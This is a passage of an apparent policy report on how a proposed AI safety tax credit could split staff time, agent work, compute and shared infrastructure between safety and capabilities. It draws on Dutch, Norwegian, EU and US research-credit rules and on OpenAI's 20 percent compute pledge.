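Under the WBSO, a Dutch scheme from 1994, a company describes its research projects to a government agency in advance and receives approval for a number of hours. Those hours reduce the wage tax it has to pay. The company must record hours by person, day and project, and update the record within ten working days. After the year ends, it reports how many hours its staff worked on the projects, and the agency corrects the tax reduction if the total is lower than the number it approved.

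The ten-day limit is worth copying for a safety credit because it rules out reconstructing a year's hours from interviews. It also gives an inspector a simple check, since the hours must be consistent with the company's records of holidays and sick leave.

In 2016, the Netherlands extended the WBSO to costs other than wages. A company can claim its actual costs or a fixed sum of €10 per hour for the first 1,800 hours and €4 per hour after that. The fixed sum saves paperwork for a small firm whose main cost is staff. It would cover little of Project B's spending on computing power, which is more than $2 for every $1 spent on staff.

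Norway limits how much a company can gain by overstating staff hours. Under its research tax credit, SkatteFUNN, an hour counts as 0.12 percent of the employee's annual salary, including overheads, up to 700 kroner, or roughly $70. A company can count at most 1,850 hours a year for each employee, so the most it can claim for one person is about 1.3m kroner, or $130,000. That is far below what AI developers pay their researchers. A safety credit with a cap of $200 an hour would cover more of their pay and still keep a few large stock awards from making up most of the claim.

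The best evidence on errors comes from the European Union, whose Court of Auditors checks a sample of payments every year. It estimated that errors affected 3.3 percent of 2023 spending in the part of the budget that includes research. Personnel costs were the main source of error in research grants. Common mistakes included wrong hourly rates, hours claimed for days the person was absent, and missing or unsigned timesheets.

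The EU responded by asking for less detail. In Horizon Europe, its current research program, a grant recipient divides an employee's annual cost by 215 to get a daily rate, and can support the claim with a monthly declaration of days worked, signed by the employee and a supervisor. This removes many opportunities to miscalculate an hourly rate, but it doesn't make the declaration of days worked more accurate.

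An error rate of about 3 percent would be excellent for a safety credit, but the comparison makes time records look more reliable than they would be for that purpose. The EU's auditors check whether a person worked on the funded project, which colleagues and calendars can often confirm. Auditors for a safety credit would also have to check what the work was for.

US universities have faced a similar problem in splitting researchers' time. A professor may teach a doctoral student, run a federally funded experiment and write a paper in the same afternoon. Under the old federal rules, universities had to certify periodically what percentage of each person's effort went to each grant. These certificates could be badly wrong. Northwestern University paid $5.5m in 2003 to settle allegations that included overstating researchers' effort. Yale paid $7.6m in 2008 to settle government allegations,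 including that some researchers had charged all their summer effort to federal grants while doing substantial unrelated work.

The government replaced those rules in December 2014. Universities still need records that accurately reflect the work, but they can rely on their internal controls and don't have to use a prescribed form of certificate. Some had already tested a simpler system in which the lead researcher confirms once a year that the salaries charged to a project are reasonable for the work done. The federal rules also state that teaching, research and administration are "often inextricably intermingled" and don't require a precise split.

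That tolerance makes more sense for a university grant than for a tax credit. The funding agency approves a grant's budget beforehand, so an inflated percentage can't raise the total above the award. A safety credit would have no such limit, and every additional percentage point would lower the developer's tax bill.

### An hour that serves both aims

Even if Project B's staff recorded every minute honestly, their timesheets would need a third category. Suppose the $60m breaks down as follows:

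| What the hours were for | Staff cost |
|---|---|
| Safety only (harm annotation and tests for dangerous behavior) | $20m |
| Capabilities only | $15m |
| Both at once | $25m |

The $25m is the staff portion of the $50m overlap that the earlier section divided between the two purposes. For the same timesheets, the credit depends on how much of this $25m the developer can claim. If it can claim none, it claims $20m of staff costs in total and receives a $5m credit. If it can claim half, the total is $32.5m and the credit about $8.1m. If it can claim all of it, the total is $45m and the credit $11.25m.

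A subsidy based on incremental cost should usually allow nothing for these hours, because the developer would have paid for them anyway. Timesheets could apply this rule if employees recorded whether each task would have been necessary had the project had no safety aim. An engineer can judge that for a week spent repairing the reward model more easily than a finance department can estimate what all of Project B would have cost without safety.

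Some tasks will still be hard to record correctly. If the repair took 30 hours, and six of those were necessary only because of the harm data, the engineer should record six hours as safety, but she may not know the number. An engineer who builds a test that the model can't cheat may also honestly say she did it for safety, even though the product team would have asked for the same test a month later.

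Allowing nothing for joint hours also removes an incentive to mislabel capabilities work. If the credit allowed half, the developer could add $7.5m to its claim by recording the $15m of capabilities work as serving both aims. Few engineers would deliberately cheat the IRS for their employer, but they would follow the timesheet's instructions, which the developer's tax department might write. An examiner should therefore read those instructions before the entries.

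### When AI agents do the research

At some developers, AI agents now do much of the work that staff timesheets would once have covered. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running an experiment and checking the result. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does.

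The index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, ranging from work done without AI to work done by AI with no human involved. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at that level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

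AI agents have no salary, so their work appears in the accounts as spending on computing power. As agents do more of the work, staff costs become a smaller share of the total and timesheets cover less of what the developer claims. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital and how researchers divide their time. A tax authority would want both measures because they would show how much of a claim depends on time records.

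The remaining staff hours also become harder to classify. Suppose an engineer supervises 30 agents at once, with 24 testing the model for dangerous behavior and six trying to make training faster. The six training agents keep failing and take up three-quarters of her attention. Her work is 80 percent safety if measured by number of agents, so all her pay would count under the employee 80 percent rule, but it is 25 percent safety if measured by attention. Attention is the better measure because her salary pays for her time, and the system can record much of that time through the instructions she writes and the results she reviews.

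There is little law on any of this. Two KPMG practitioners, writing in Bloomberg Government (*AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape*, 2026), found no guidance or case law on how AI-assisted software development affects the ordinary research credit. They suggest that companies rely more on records their engineers already produce, such as task tickets, notes on code changes and code review discussions.

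These records have advantages over a timesheet because software timestamps them, they cover nearly every task, and engineers need them to do their jobs. But people still write the descriptions. The same article raises the question of whether a ticket titled "Bug: Page crashes" could become "Failed Experiment: AI-generated concurrency model causes deadlock", followed by an account of the hypothesis and how the test disproved it. The new version may describe the work fairly, but the example also shows how easily a company could change its evidence without changing what its engineers do. A safety credit would give the company a reason to add the word "safety" to many tickets.

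A log of an AI agent's work can show when a task ran, what instructions the agent received, which files it changed and how much computing power it used. The log could replace a timesheet for those facts. Someone would still have to decide what each task was for, and with millions of tasks they would probably need another model to do it.

Anthropic has already done something similar, building an index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and using its own models to rate how much of the work AI had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. No tax depended on those ratings, but if a developer used its own model to sort tasks into safety and capabilities for the credit, it would gain from every doubtful task classified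 as safety, and it could reword the model's instructions until it liked the total.

Even an unbiased classifier could overstate safety work because most tasks at a developer are not for safety. Suppose agents complete 100,000 equally expensive tasks, of which 10,000 are for safety, and the classifier gets 95 percent of each type right. It correctly labels 9,500 safety tasks but mislabels 4,500 of the other 90,000 as safety. The developer would report 14,000 safety tasks, 40 percent too many.

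The IRS could correct this kind of error by having independent experts label a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's answers. If the true share were 10 percent, a sample of 400 tasks would usually come within three percentage points of it. That margin is wide, so a large claim would need a larger sample, weighted toward expensive tasks. The developer should also have to finalize the classifier and its instructions before the year starts.

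Agent logs can't replace time records for people whose work the logs don't cover. In one week in July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the computing power that agents directed. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests among the work that counted as safety. A developer with similar figures would roughly double its claim if it applied the share from its agent logs to the rest of its research and development.

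Outside reviewers have begun to examine this kind of internal evidence. Anthropic provided internal data and interviews with its researchers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research, not its purpose. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

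The IRS could get the records more easily, because it can summon them and has to keep tax information confidential, but interpreting them would be harder. METR saw the material before the redactions and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An examiner would have the same difficulty with the log of an agent whose only instruction was to improve the reward model.

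## How can compute and shared infrastructure be split?

The hypothetical developer spends $600m on computing power for its three projects, three times what it pays their staff, and another $200m on infrastructure that all three share. Computing power is easier to trace than staff time because a program assigns the processors and keeps a log. The log separates jobs almost to the second, but it can't divide a single job between safety and capabilities, and some of the cluster's costs don't belong to any job.

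### What a cluster records

A cluster is a large set of processors, mostly graphics chips (GPUs), wired together so that thousands of them can work on one task. To run something on it, an engineer submits a job to the scheduler, a program that decides when the job runs and on which processors. For each job, a typical scheduler records who submitted it, the account or project it belongs to, how many processors it held, when it started and stopped, its priority, and whether it finished or crashed. Multiplying processors by hours gives processor hours, so a job that holds 1,000 processors for ten hours uses 10,000.

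The scheduler fills in most of these entries automatically, so they are better evidence than a timesheet. The project tag is weaker evidence because a person picks it or leaves it on the default. An engineer who has run out of compute hours may run a coding experiment on a colleague's safety account, and the experiment is then recorded as safety work even though no one meant to deceive the IRS.

The log also records only how long a job held its processors, not how much arithmetic they did. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, with more waiting, debugging and failed jobs, as Denain and Wu explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). A split based on arithmetic would therefore assign less of the cost to a safety team that mostly runs experiments. Hours are the better measure because the developer still pays for a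 processor while it sits idle in an experiment, when nobody else can use it.

### The price of a processor hour

The hourly price of a rented processor is the rent divided by the hours rented. If the developer pays $2 an hour, its $600m buys 300 million processor hours, of which Project A uses 10 million, Project B 70 million and Project C 220 million. That rate is within the $1.50 to $3 range that Denain and Wu assume for Nvidia's H800 chip.

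Chip rents change a lot, however. Augment's *OpenAI*, a page for investors, cites reports that the rent for an H100, a similar Nvidia chip, fell from nearly $8 an hour in early 2024 to about $1.70 in late 2025, then rose to about $2.35 by March 2026. A developer could hold contracts from several of those dates and pay very different rents for identical chips. If it charged Project A's 10 million hours to an old contract at $6, the project's computing power would cost $60m instead of $20m, and the credit would rise by $10m. Charging every project the same average rate for the same type of chip would prevent this. The charges to all projects, plus the cost of any remaining idle time, must then add up to what the developer paid.

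If a developer owns its processors, their purchase price has to be spread over their useful life. For a $30,000 processor that is busy 80 percent of the time, the purchase price comes to $1.07 per hour of use over four years, or $0.71 over six, before electricity and repairs. This is the same depreciation problem that led Thomas to call cost allocations arbitrary. A safety credit could at least require developers to use the same lifespan as in their published accounts, where a shorter lifespan reduces reported profits.

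The ordinary research credit avoids the problem by excluding depreciation, but Meta has found a way to claim for chips it buys. It classes its AI data centers as "pilot models", meaning experiments that might fail. This cut its tax bill by about $2bn for 2024 and $3.9bn for 2025, according to TechRadar's *Meta told the IRS its AI data centers are experimental to shave*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. The classification treats the chips as research supplies, although they are commercially proven products, as Yeni Şafak's *Meta classifies AI data centers as 'experimental' to claim billions in tax* points out. Meta's accounts list its research credits first among the tax positions that the IRS might challenge. If a safety credit accepted this treatment, a company could claim the credit on a chip's full price in the year it bought the chip, even if the chip ran safety experiments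 for only that year and trained commercial models for the next four.

An examiner without access to the logs could estimate the cost of a training run from outside. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per processor hour

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, could have cost from $12m to $56m, based on Denain and Wu's ranges of 15 to 35 percent for utilization and $1.50 to $3 for price. An examiner could use that range to question a claim of $200m, but would need the logs to choose between $20m and $40m.

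### Experiments and final training runs

Computing power is hardest to divide for the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. The computing power used for experiments is often easier to divide, because each experiment has its own owner and question.

Experiments and other preparatory work also seem to account for most of the money. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about $500m out of $5bn. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Both disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are rough estimates for three companies, and MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02.

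They are also getting old. OpenAI's research compute was on course to reach about $9bn in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. For 2026 the company has committed to spending about $50bn on all its computing power, including for serving customers, which is roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The share going to final runs may have changed along with the total.

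If the pattern still holds, project tags could sort much more of the spending than one would expect from considering only a single huge training run. They wouldn't sort all of it, because a small experiment with a new reward model can serve safety and capabilities as inseparably as the final run does.

Even simpler categories, such as training and research compute, are hard for outsiders to separate. News reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3bn for training compute and $1bn for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which made the total research cost $2bn, and then combined it with training because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguished the two. A tax return would have to define its categories much more precisely.

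### Staff cost or compute cost?

The $200m of shared infrastructure needs an allocation key. Two obvious options from the previous sections, staff cost and compute cost, produce very different splits.

Suppose first that half of Project B counts as safety work. Safety then accounts for $70m of the $200m spent on project staff ($40m from Project A and $30m from Project B), or 35 percent. It accounts for $90m of the $600m spent on project compute ($20m from Project A and $70m from Project B), or 15 percent. Splitting the shared infrastructure by staff cost therefore assigns $70m of it to safety, while splitting it by compute cost assigns $30m. At a 25 percent credit rate, that $40m difference changes the credit by $10m.

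Counting only Project B's incremental cost ($20m for staff and $10m for computing power) makes the gap wider.

| Key | Safety's part with half of Project B counted | Credit | Safety's part with only the extra $30m counted | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cost | 35%, or $70m | $17.5m | 30%, or $60m | $15m |
| All project costs | 20%, or $40m | $10m | 11.25%, or $22.5m | $5.6m |
| Compute cost | 15%, or $30m | $7.5m | 5%, or $10m | $2.5m |

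The allocation keys give different splits because this developer's safety work uses many staff and relatively little compute. Staff cost twice as much as compute in Project A, but less than a quarter as much as compute in Project C. Real developers may well be similar, since only 6 percent of research compute went to safety in Anthropic's July figures.

Compute cost is a better key than staff cost for splitting a cluster, because a cluster's cost depends on the number of processors and how long they run. A safety researcher who spends a month reading transcripts adds to the staff cost but puts no load on the network. Staff cost would be a sensible key for office space, if the credit covered it.

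Splitting the cluster's cost by headcount would be worse than either. The developer could hire a few hundred low-paid annotators to compare answers for harm, and safety's share of the cost would jump even though annotators barely use the cluster.

### Idle processors, failed runs and borrowed models

Splitting all of the $200m by compute cost may look too crude. Suppose it consists of $80m for unused reserved processor time, $40m for data storage, $30m for the engineers who run the cluster, and $50m for networks, security and software.

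Idle time arises because a large training run needs thousands of processors at the same moment, so a developer reserves enough for its busiest weeks. At $2 an hour, the $80m of idle time is 40 million hours, about 12 percent of everything the developer reserved. Splitting it by the hours each team used is safer than charging it to the team that made the reservation. Under the reservation method, a safety team could reserve 20 million hours and use 10 million, capabilities jobs could borrow the rest every night, and the developer could still claim all 20 million. Splitting by use counts borrowed hours for the borrower. Safety used 15 percent of the busy hours, so it is charged for 15 percent of the idle time, or $12m.

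A strict incremental rule would probably allocate none of the idle time to safety work. If Project C's training runs determine how many processors the developer reserves, the developer would have had the same idle hours without any safety work.

The same reasoning applies to safety jobs that run on spare processor time. Suppose half of Project A's hours were low-priority jobs on processors reserved for Project C, and the scheduler could stop those jobs whenever Project C needed the processors. The developer had already paid for the processors, but the average rate would charge $10m to safety for those hours and produce $2.5m of credit. Cloud companies sell interruptible processor time at a discount, and that lower price would be a fairer charge. Such a rule is possible because the scheduler records each job's priority.

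Developers can also rent out processors they don't need. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents some of its data-center capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Under the statute for the ordinary research credit, reproduced in OpenJurist's *26 USC 41*, a company can't count what it pays for computers to the extent that it receives money from others for the use of substantially identical property. A safety credit should copy that rule so that the government doesn't help pay for capacity that a third party is already paying for.

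If a safety experiment crashes, its compute hours still count as safety work. When a joint training run crashes and restarts from its last saved copy, the lost hours should follow the same split as the rest of the run. Each job's tag as safety or capabilities work should be final when the job starts. Otherwise, a company could spend $30m on a capabilities run that produces a useless model, relabel it as a study of how training goes wrong, and claim a $7.5m credit.

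The sums are much larger when a safety team borrows a model. Suppose Project C uses $300m of computing power to train a base model, the general model that later training builds on. The safety team then takes a copy and spends $5m testing ways to make it more honest. The experiments needed the base model, so the developer might want to charge part of the $300m to safety. If safety experiments made up 2 percent of all later use of the model, a usage key would assign them $6m of its cost, more than the $5m spent on the experiments.

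A subsidy should cover none of the base model's training cost, because the developer would have trained the model anyway. The $5m is the whole extra cost. A usage key would also be awkward to administer, since the later use might continue for years after the tax year in which the developer paid for the training. But if the safety team trains a model for its own purposes, such as one it teaches to deceive so that it can test detection methods, that model's whole cost is safety spending, unless the developer later turns it into a product.

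A natural way to measure storage is to multiply the amount of data by how long the developer keeps it. Most files sit in a folder with an owner, so a safety team's own results are easy to find. Saved copies of large models take up far more room and mostly belong to Project C. Logs of customers' conversations are harder to assign, because the developer may keep them both to catch misuse and to improve the product. If safety's share of the storage is 10 percent, it is allocated $4m of the cost.

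The cluster's engineers could log which team each repair was for, but some repairs, such as fixing a network fault, serve every team. The number of jobs is a bad basis for splitting the engineers' cost, even though the scheduler already records it, because safety teams may run thousands of small tests while a capabilities team runs one enormous job. A safety team with 60 percent of the jobs but 15 percent of the processor hours would be assigned $18m of the engineers' $30m cost by job count, compared with $4.5m by processor hours.

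The remaining $50m for networks, security and software can also be split by processor hours, which gives safety $7.5m. Safety's share of the four items then totals $28m, compared with $30m under the single compute-cost key. Splitting the items separately therefore changes the credit by only $0.5m. That's a good reason to use one key for the whole cluster and focus any debate on the choice between staff and compute, which was worth twenty times as much.

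### Fixing the key in advance

If the developer can choose its allocation key after the year ends, its tax department will calculate the credit under each key and claim the largest. The usual safeguard is to require consistency from year to year. For example, US taxpayers generally need the IRS's consent to change an accounting method.

A consistency rule stops a developer from switching allocation keys every year, but the developer can still choose the first key to its advantage. It already knows whether its safety work relies more on staff or on chips, so it can pick the key that favors it. The hypothetical developer would choose staff cost in the first year and keep it until the credit expired. The law should therefore name the key. For a cluster, the key should be processor hours at the average rate for each type of chip.

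One drawback of naming the key is that developers can adapt to it. Under a compute key, each hour of processor time spent on safety also shifts some shared cost to safety. Suppose a developer spent $6m on processor time to rerun old safety tests for no reason. Safety's share of compute would rise from 15 percent to about 15.8 percent, and the shared infrastructure assigned to it would rise by about $1.7m. The credit would grow by about $1.9m, well short of the $6m spent, so the developer would lose money on the wasted compute.

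A developer will occasionally be justified in changing its method, for example if it moves from its own data center to a cloud provider whose price already includes storage and engineers. It should then have to recalculate the previous year's spending under the new method. Otherwise, in the half-of-B example, switching from a compute key to a staff key would raise reported safety spending by $40m without any new research, enough to exceed the previous-year threshold in the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

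### What the ordinary research credit leaves out

A safety credit could avoid much of this by covering fewer shared costs. The ordinary research credit excludes general administration, as well as a building's water, gas and electricity, which the IRS regulation on research expenses treats as overhead. The regulation makes an exception for "extraordinary" electricity if the company can prove that the special character of its research required it, and gives laser and nuclear research as examples. A developer with its own data center would surely argue that its training cluster also qualifies. The IRS could reply that the same chips also draw a great deal of power when they serve customers, so the electricity use isn't due to any special character of the research.

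Whether a cluster engineer's work counts would depend on how directly it supports research. The regulation counts a worker who cleans laboratory equipment used in research, but not a janitor who cleans the laboratory. An engineer who replaces broken processors during an experiment resembles the worker who cleans the equipment. Someone who negotiates the data center's lease is doing general administration.

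If a safety credit copied these rules and only the idle time and the engineers qualified, the shared pool would shrink from $200m to $110m. The choice between the two allocation keys would then change the credit by $5.5m instead of $10m. Even the idle time might not qualify, because the statute covers computers used "in the conduct of qualified research", and idle computers are not being used. Without the idle time, only the engineers' $30m would remain, and the choice of key would change the credit by $1.5m. A narrow pool leaves out some costs of safety work, but a fixed overhead rate could cover those without a key.

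Even rented processors may not qualify for the ordinary credit. Regulations from 1989 require that someone else own and operate the computer, that it be off the company's premises, and that the company not be its "primary user". The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* notes that the rules define neither "computer" nor "primary", though "primary" could naturally mean more than half of the use. A developer that reserves a block of chips for itself is the main user of those chips, but perhaps not of the whole data center. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize the rule. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), a column by the law professor Andrew Leahey, supports the request, arguing that exclusive use isn't the same as ownership. Leahey suggests presuming, unless the IRS can show otherwise, that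 a company is buying a service if the provider owns, runs and houses the equipment and bears the risks of ownership. The Treasury doesn't appear to have replied publicly or proposed new rules. If a safety credit copied the present test, all $140m of Project B's computing power could be ineligible, even if the developer had metered it carefully.

### Twenty percent of what?

OpenAI's pledge to its superalignment team is the best-known attempt to set aside a share of computing power for safety, and it shows that a percentage means little without definitions. In July 2023 the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). One of them said there was never a clear metric. Nobody told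 the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of it in the last year.

"Secured to date" fixes the amount the percentage applies to, while a developer's total keeps growing. Suppose a developer has secured $1,000m of computing power when it makes the same promise. Twenty percent is $200m, or $50m a year for four years. If the developer spends $1,000m on computing power in the first year and doubles that every year, it would still keep its promise, even though the $50m falls from 5 percent of its spending in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

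That wouldn't excuse OpenAI if the sources are right, because they compared the team's compute with what the company had secured by July 2023. But it does affect the figure that Arbel and others cite. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. That figure and the pledged 20 percent may be shares of different totals, so one can't compare them directly.

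OpenAI's account differs on which computing counts toward the pledge. In a 2024 letter, a group of U.S. senators asked the company what it was doing to meet the pledge or, if it wasn't, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). It also said that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. Both sides could therefore be right about the amounts and still disagree about whether OpenAI was keeping its word. The criticism comes mostly from anonymous sources, and none of these accounts includes a count of processor hours.

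The same argument could arise within the hypothetical developer. Safety accounts for 3 percent of its project compute if only Project A counts, 15 percent if half of Project B is included, and 27 percent if all of it is. A developer that wanted to announce 20 percent could do so by counting most of its post-training as safety.

Chip quality and job priority matter as well. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra processors between budgets. A researcher told The New Yorker that most of the team's computing power was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. An hour on an old chip, in a job that others can interrupt, is worth less than an hour on a new chip during a deadline week. Counting raw hours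 would treat them as equal and overstate what such a team received. Pricing each hour by chip type and priority corrects for most of this.

For a safety credit, the numerator should be the priced hours, over the tax year, of jobs that carried a safety tag when they started. The denominator for shared infrastructure should include everything that runs on the cluster. Project A's direct costs don't need a denominator, because the credit is calculated from dollars spent rather than shares. If the developer's cluster also spent 300 million hours a year answering customers' questions, priced at the same rate as the research hours, safety's share of all the work would fall from 15 percent to 7.5 percent. Leaving out the customer hours would double the shared costs that the developer could claim, from $15m to $30m.

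## What would a fixed percentage achieve?

Every method so far requires someone to measure or judge how much of a mixed project served safety. Congress could instead write a percentage into the law, so that a developer could count, say, 25 percent of any training run that serves both purposes. This would be a safe harbor, a fixed figure that a taxpayer may use instead of proving the actual one. It would end many arguments over Project B, but one percentage will be wrong for most projects, and developers will readily use it when it overstates how much of their project served safety.

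### The rule for dual-function software

The closest precedent is the ordinary research credit's treatment of internal-use software. In 1986 Congress excluded most software that a company develops for its own use, such as a payroll system. When the Treasury and the IRS proposed the current rules in the Federal Register (2015), they reasoned that a company probably captures all the benefit of its back-office software, while software that outsiders use benefits other people too. The case for a safety credit is similar, since the credit would pay for benefits that the developer doesn't keep.

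Many systems do both jobs. A retailer's software may take customers' orders and also feed the company's accounts. The regulation calls this dual-function software and treats it as follows:

1. It presumes that the whole system is for internal use, so none of the cost counts.
2. If the company can identify a part that only serves outsiders, that part escapes the presumption.
3. The company may count 25 percent of the cost of whatever remains, if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of the use.

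The work must also qualify as research in the usual way. The company has to forecast the use when development begins, by an objective method such as processing time, the amount of data transferred or the number of screens.

The eCFR text illustrates the rule with software that cost $50,000 to develop. If half of that cost belongs to a part that serves only outsiders, the company counts $25,000. If it can't separate any such part but expects outsiders to account for 15 percent of the use, it counts a quarter of the cost, or $12,500. If it expects only 5 percent, it counts nothing, unless the software passes a stricter test for unusually innovative and risky projects. If it can separate half of the cost and expects 15 percent outside use of the rest, it counts $25,000 plus a quarter of the other $25,000, or $31,250.

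### What companies objected to

The proposal received ten comments on the government's website, and the government answered the main complaints in its final version, published in the Federal Register in October 2016. Several of these complaints would apply almost word for word to a safety credit.

Some commenters thought the rule was too much work. They said that most companies don't track which parts of their software deal with outsiders, and that the steps needed to reach the 25 percent might cost more than they were worth. One pointed out that a system doesn't always divide into parts that each do only one job. The Treasury replied that the safe harbor is optional, and that without it a company with an indivisible system would have to pass the stricter innovation test or get nothing. Law firms had already noticed that the parts were hard to separate, and Mondaq's *Proposed regulations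 would expand US research credit for software development* suggested that this difficulty might be the reason for the 25 percent.

Another commenter called the fixed 25 percent unfair, arguing that a company that has to forecast outside use anyway should be able to count that share of the cost. If it expected 40 percent of a system's use to come from outside, it would count 40 percent of the cost. The Treasury answered only that the company would otherwise get nothing, which is true but doesn't explain why the figure is 25 percent.

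A better defense of a flat rate is that it would leave the developer and the IRS less to dispute. If the forecast set the percentage, each percentage point on $170m of joint work would change a safety credit by $425,000, and both sides would have reason to contest it. Under a flat rate, the forecast only has to show whether the share is above or below 10 percent.

Companies also objected to forecasting software's use at the start, because software changes during development and few developers plan so precisely. One company asked for a way to reclassify software later. The Treasury refused, saying that Congress meant the credit as an incentive to do research and not "an unanticipated reward for doing so". The same reasoning applies to an AI safety credit, because a developer that learns in December that its training run happened to make the model safer didn't need a credit to start the run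 in March.

The Treasury also rejected a proposal to let a whole system qualify once outsiders account for 80 percent of its use. It said that separating out a qualifying part already works much like the shrinking-back rule, and that the law excluding internal software has no 80 percent test.

### Applying the rule to Project B

A safety version of this rule would presume that mixed training is capabilities work. Suppose, as in the section on business components, that $30m of Project B paid for a separate safety filter. The developer could count the filter in full and 25 percent of the rest:

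claim = $30m + 25% × $170m = $72.5m

The credit would be about $18.1m, compared with $7.5m if it were based on incremental cost. The claimed cost is still below the $80m that a safety-only project would have cost, so it can be defended as a fair share. But it is too generous as a subsidy, because the filter is the only extra cost of safety and the developer would have spent the other $170m anyway.

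If the $30m paid for annotations, tests and a longer training run, as it did originally, the developer could separate only the $20m for annotations and tests. It would then count $20m plus a quarter of the remaining $180m, or $65m. If it couldn't separate anything, it would count a quarter of the whole $200m, or $50m. Each dollar the developer moves from the mixed part to the safety part raises its claim by 75 cents, so it has a good reason to keep records of separate safety work.

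A flat rate has a worse effect on spending that stays in the mixed part. The government pays 6.25 cents of every mixed dollar, whatever the developer buys, because 25 percent of that dollar earns a 25 percent credit. Adding $10m of safety data that can't be separated from the run would earn $625,000, instead of the $2.5m it would earn if all of it counted as safety spending. Spending another $140m on computing power for the same run, purely to make the model more capable, would earn $8.75m. Much of a credit meant to favor safety would become a small subsidy for training large models.

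### Ten percent of what?

The 10 percent threshold keeps a company from claiming 25 percent of the cost of a system that outsiders hardly use. In a safety credit, the same threshold would keep a developer from claiming 25 percent of the cost of an enormous training run by adding a few safety examples to it.

It would also create another cliff. If Project B's joint $170m had a safety share of 9 percent, none of it would count. At 10 percent, $42.5m would count and the credit would rise by $10.6m. That $42.5m is two and a half times the $17m safety share.

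Applying the threshold to Project B requires deciding how to count joint work, which a fixed percentage was supposed to avoid. Under incremental cost, the safety share of the joint part is zero, because the developer would have paid for all of it without the safety aim. The developer can then claim only the filter's $30m, which is the right answer for a subsidy. Under the Shapley value, safety's share of the whole project is $55m, including $30m for the filter. The remaining $25m is about 15 percent of the joint part, so the developer meets the threshold and collects the extra $10.6m.

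Measuring use instead of cost wouldn't settle whether a project meets the percentage. A server can count the outsiders who log in to a company's software, but a trained model has no safety users to count. The developer could count the comparisons in its training data that concern harm. But because harmful requests need longer discussion, those might make up 8 percent of the comparisons and 14 percent of the text, and the project would fail on the first measure and pass on the second.

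The Treasury allows any method that is objective and reasonable for the company's industry because software differs widely between industries. A safety credit would cover only one industry, whose methods are still new, so the law could name a single measure. The share of training text devoted to safety would work, with an independent sample used to check the labels. It is a poor measure of cost, but the company and the government could both count it before training begins.

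### Optional and compulsory rates

A company that can choose between a fixed rate and its actual figure will choose whichever is higher. Suppose two mixed projects cost $100m each, and their developers can prove that safety's share of the cost is 10 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second.

| Safety's true share | True safety cost | Claim with an optional 25 percent | Claim with a compulsory 25 percent |
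|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $10m | $25m | $25m |
| 60 percent | $60m | $60m | $25m |
| Total | $70m | $85m | $50m |

With an optional rate of 25 percent, the two claims together exceed the true cost by $15m, even though the rate is below the average true share of 35 percent. Only the first developer uses the rate, because the second never accepts less than it can prove. Any optional rate above 10 percent would therefore cause an excess here.

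A compulsory 25 percent would allow $20m too little in qualifying costs overall. Congress could correct the total by setting the rate at 35 percent, but that would allow the first developer $25m too much and the second $25m too little. The second developer would also have no reason to keep its safety share as high as 60 percent.

The software rule is less generous than this optional version, because a company can't claim more than 25 percent just by proving a higher share. It has to separate the qualifying part or pass the innovation test. This limits the government's cost but creates the unfairness that the commenter described. A safety credit should have the same restriction. If developers could submit their own estimates for any joint training run, the fixed rate would settle only the small claims, and the IRS would be left to dispute the large ones.

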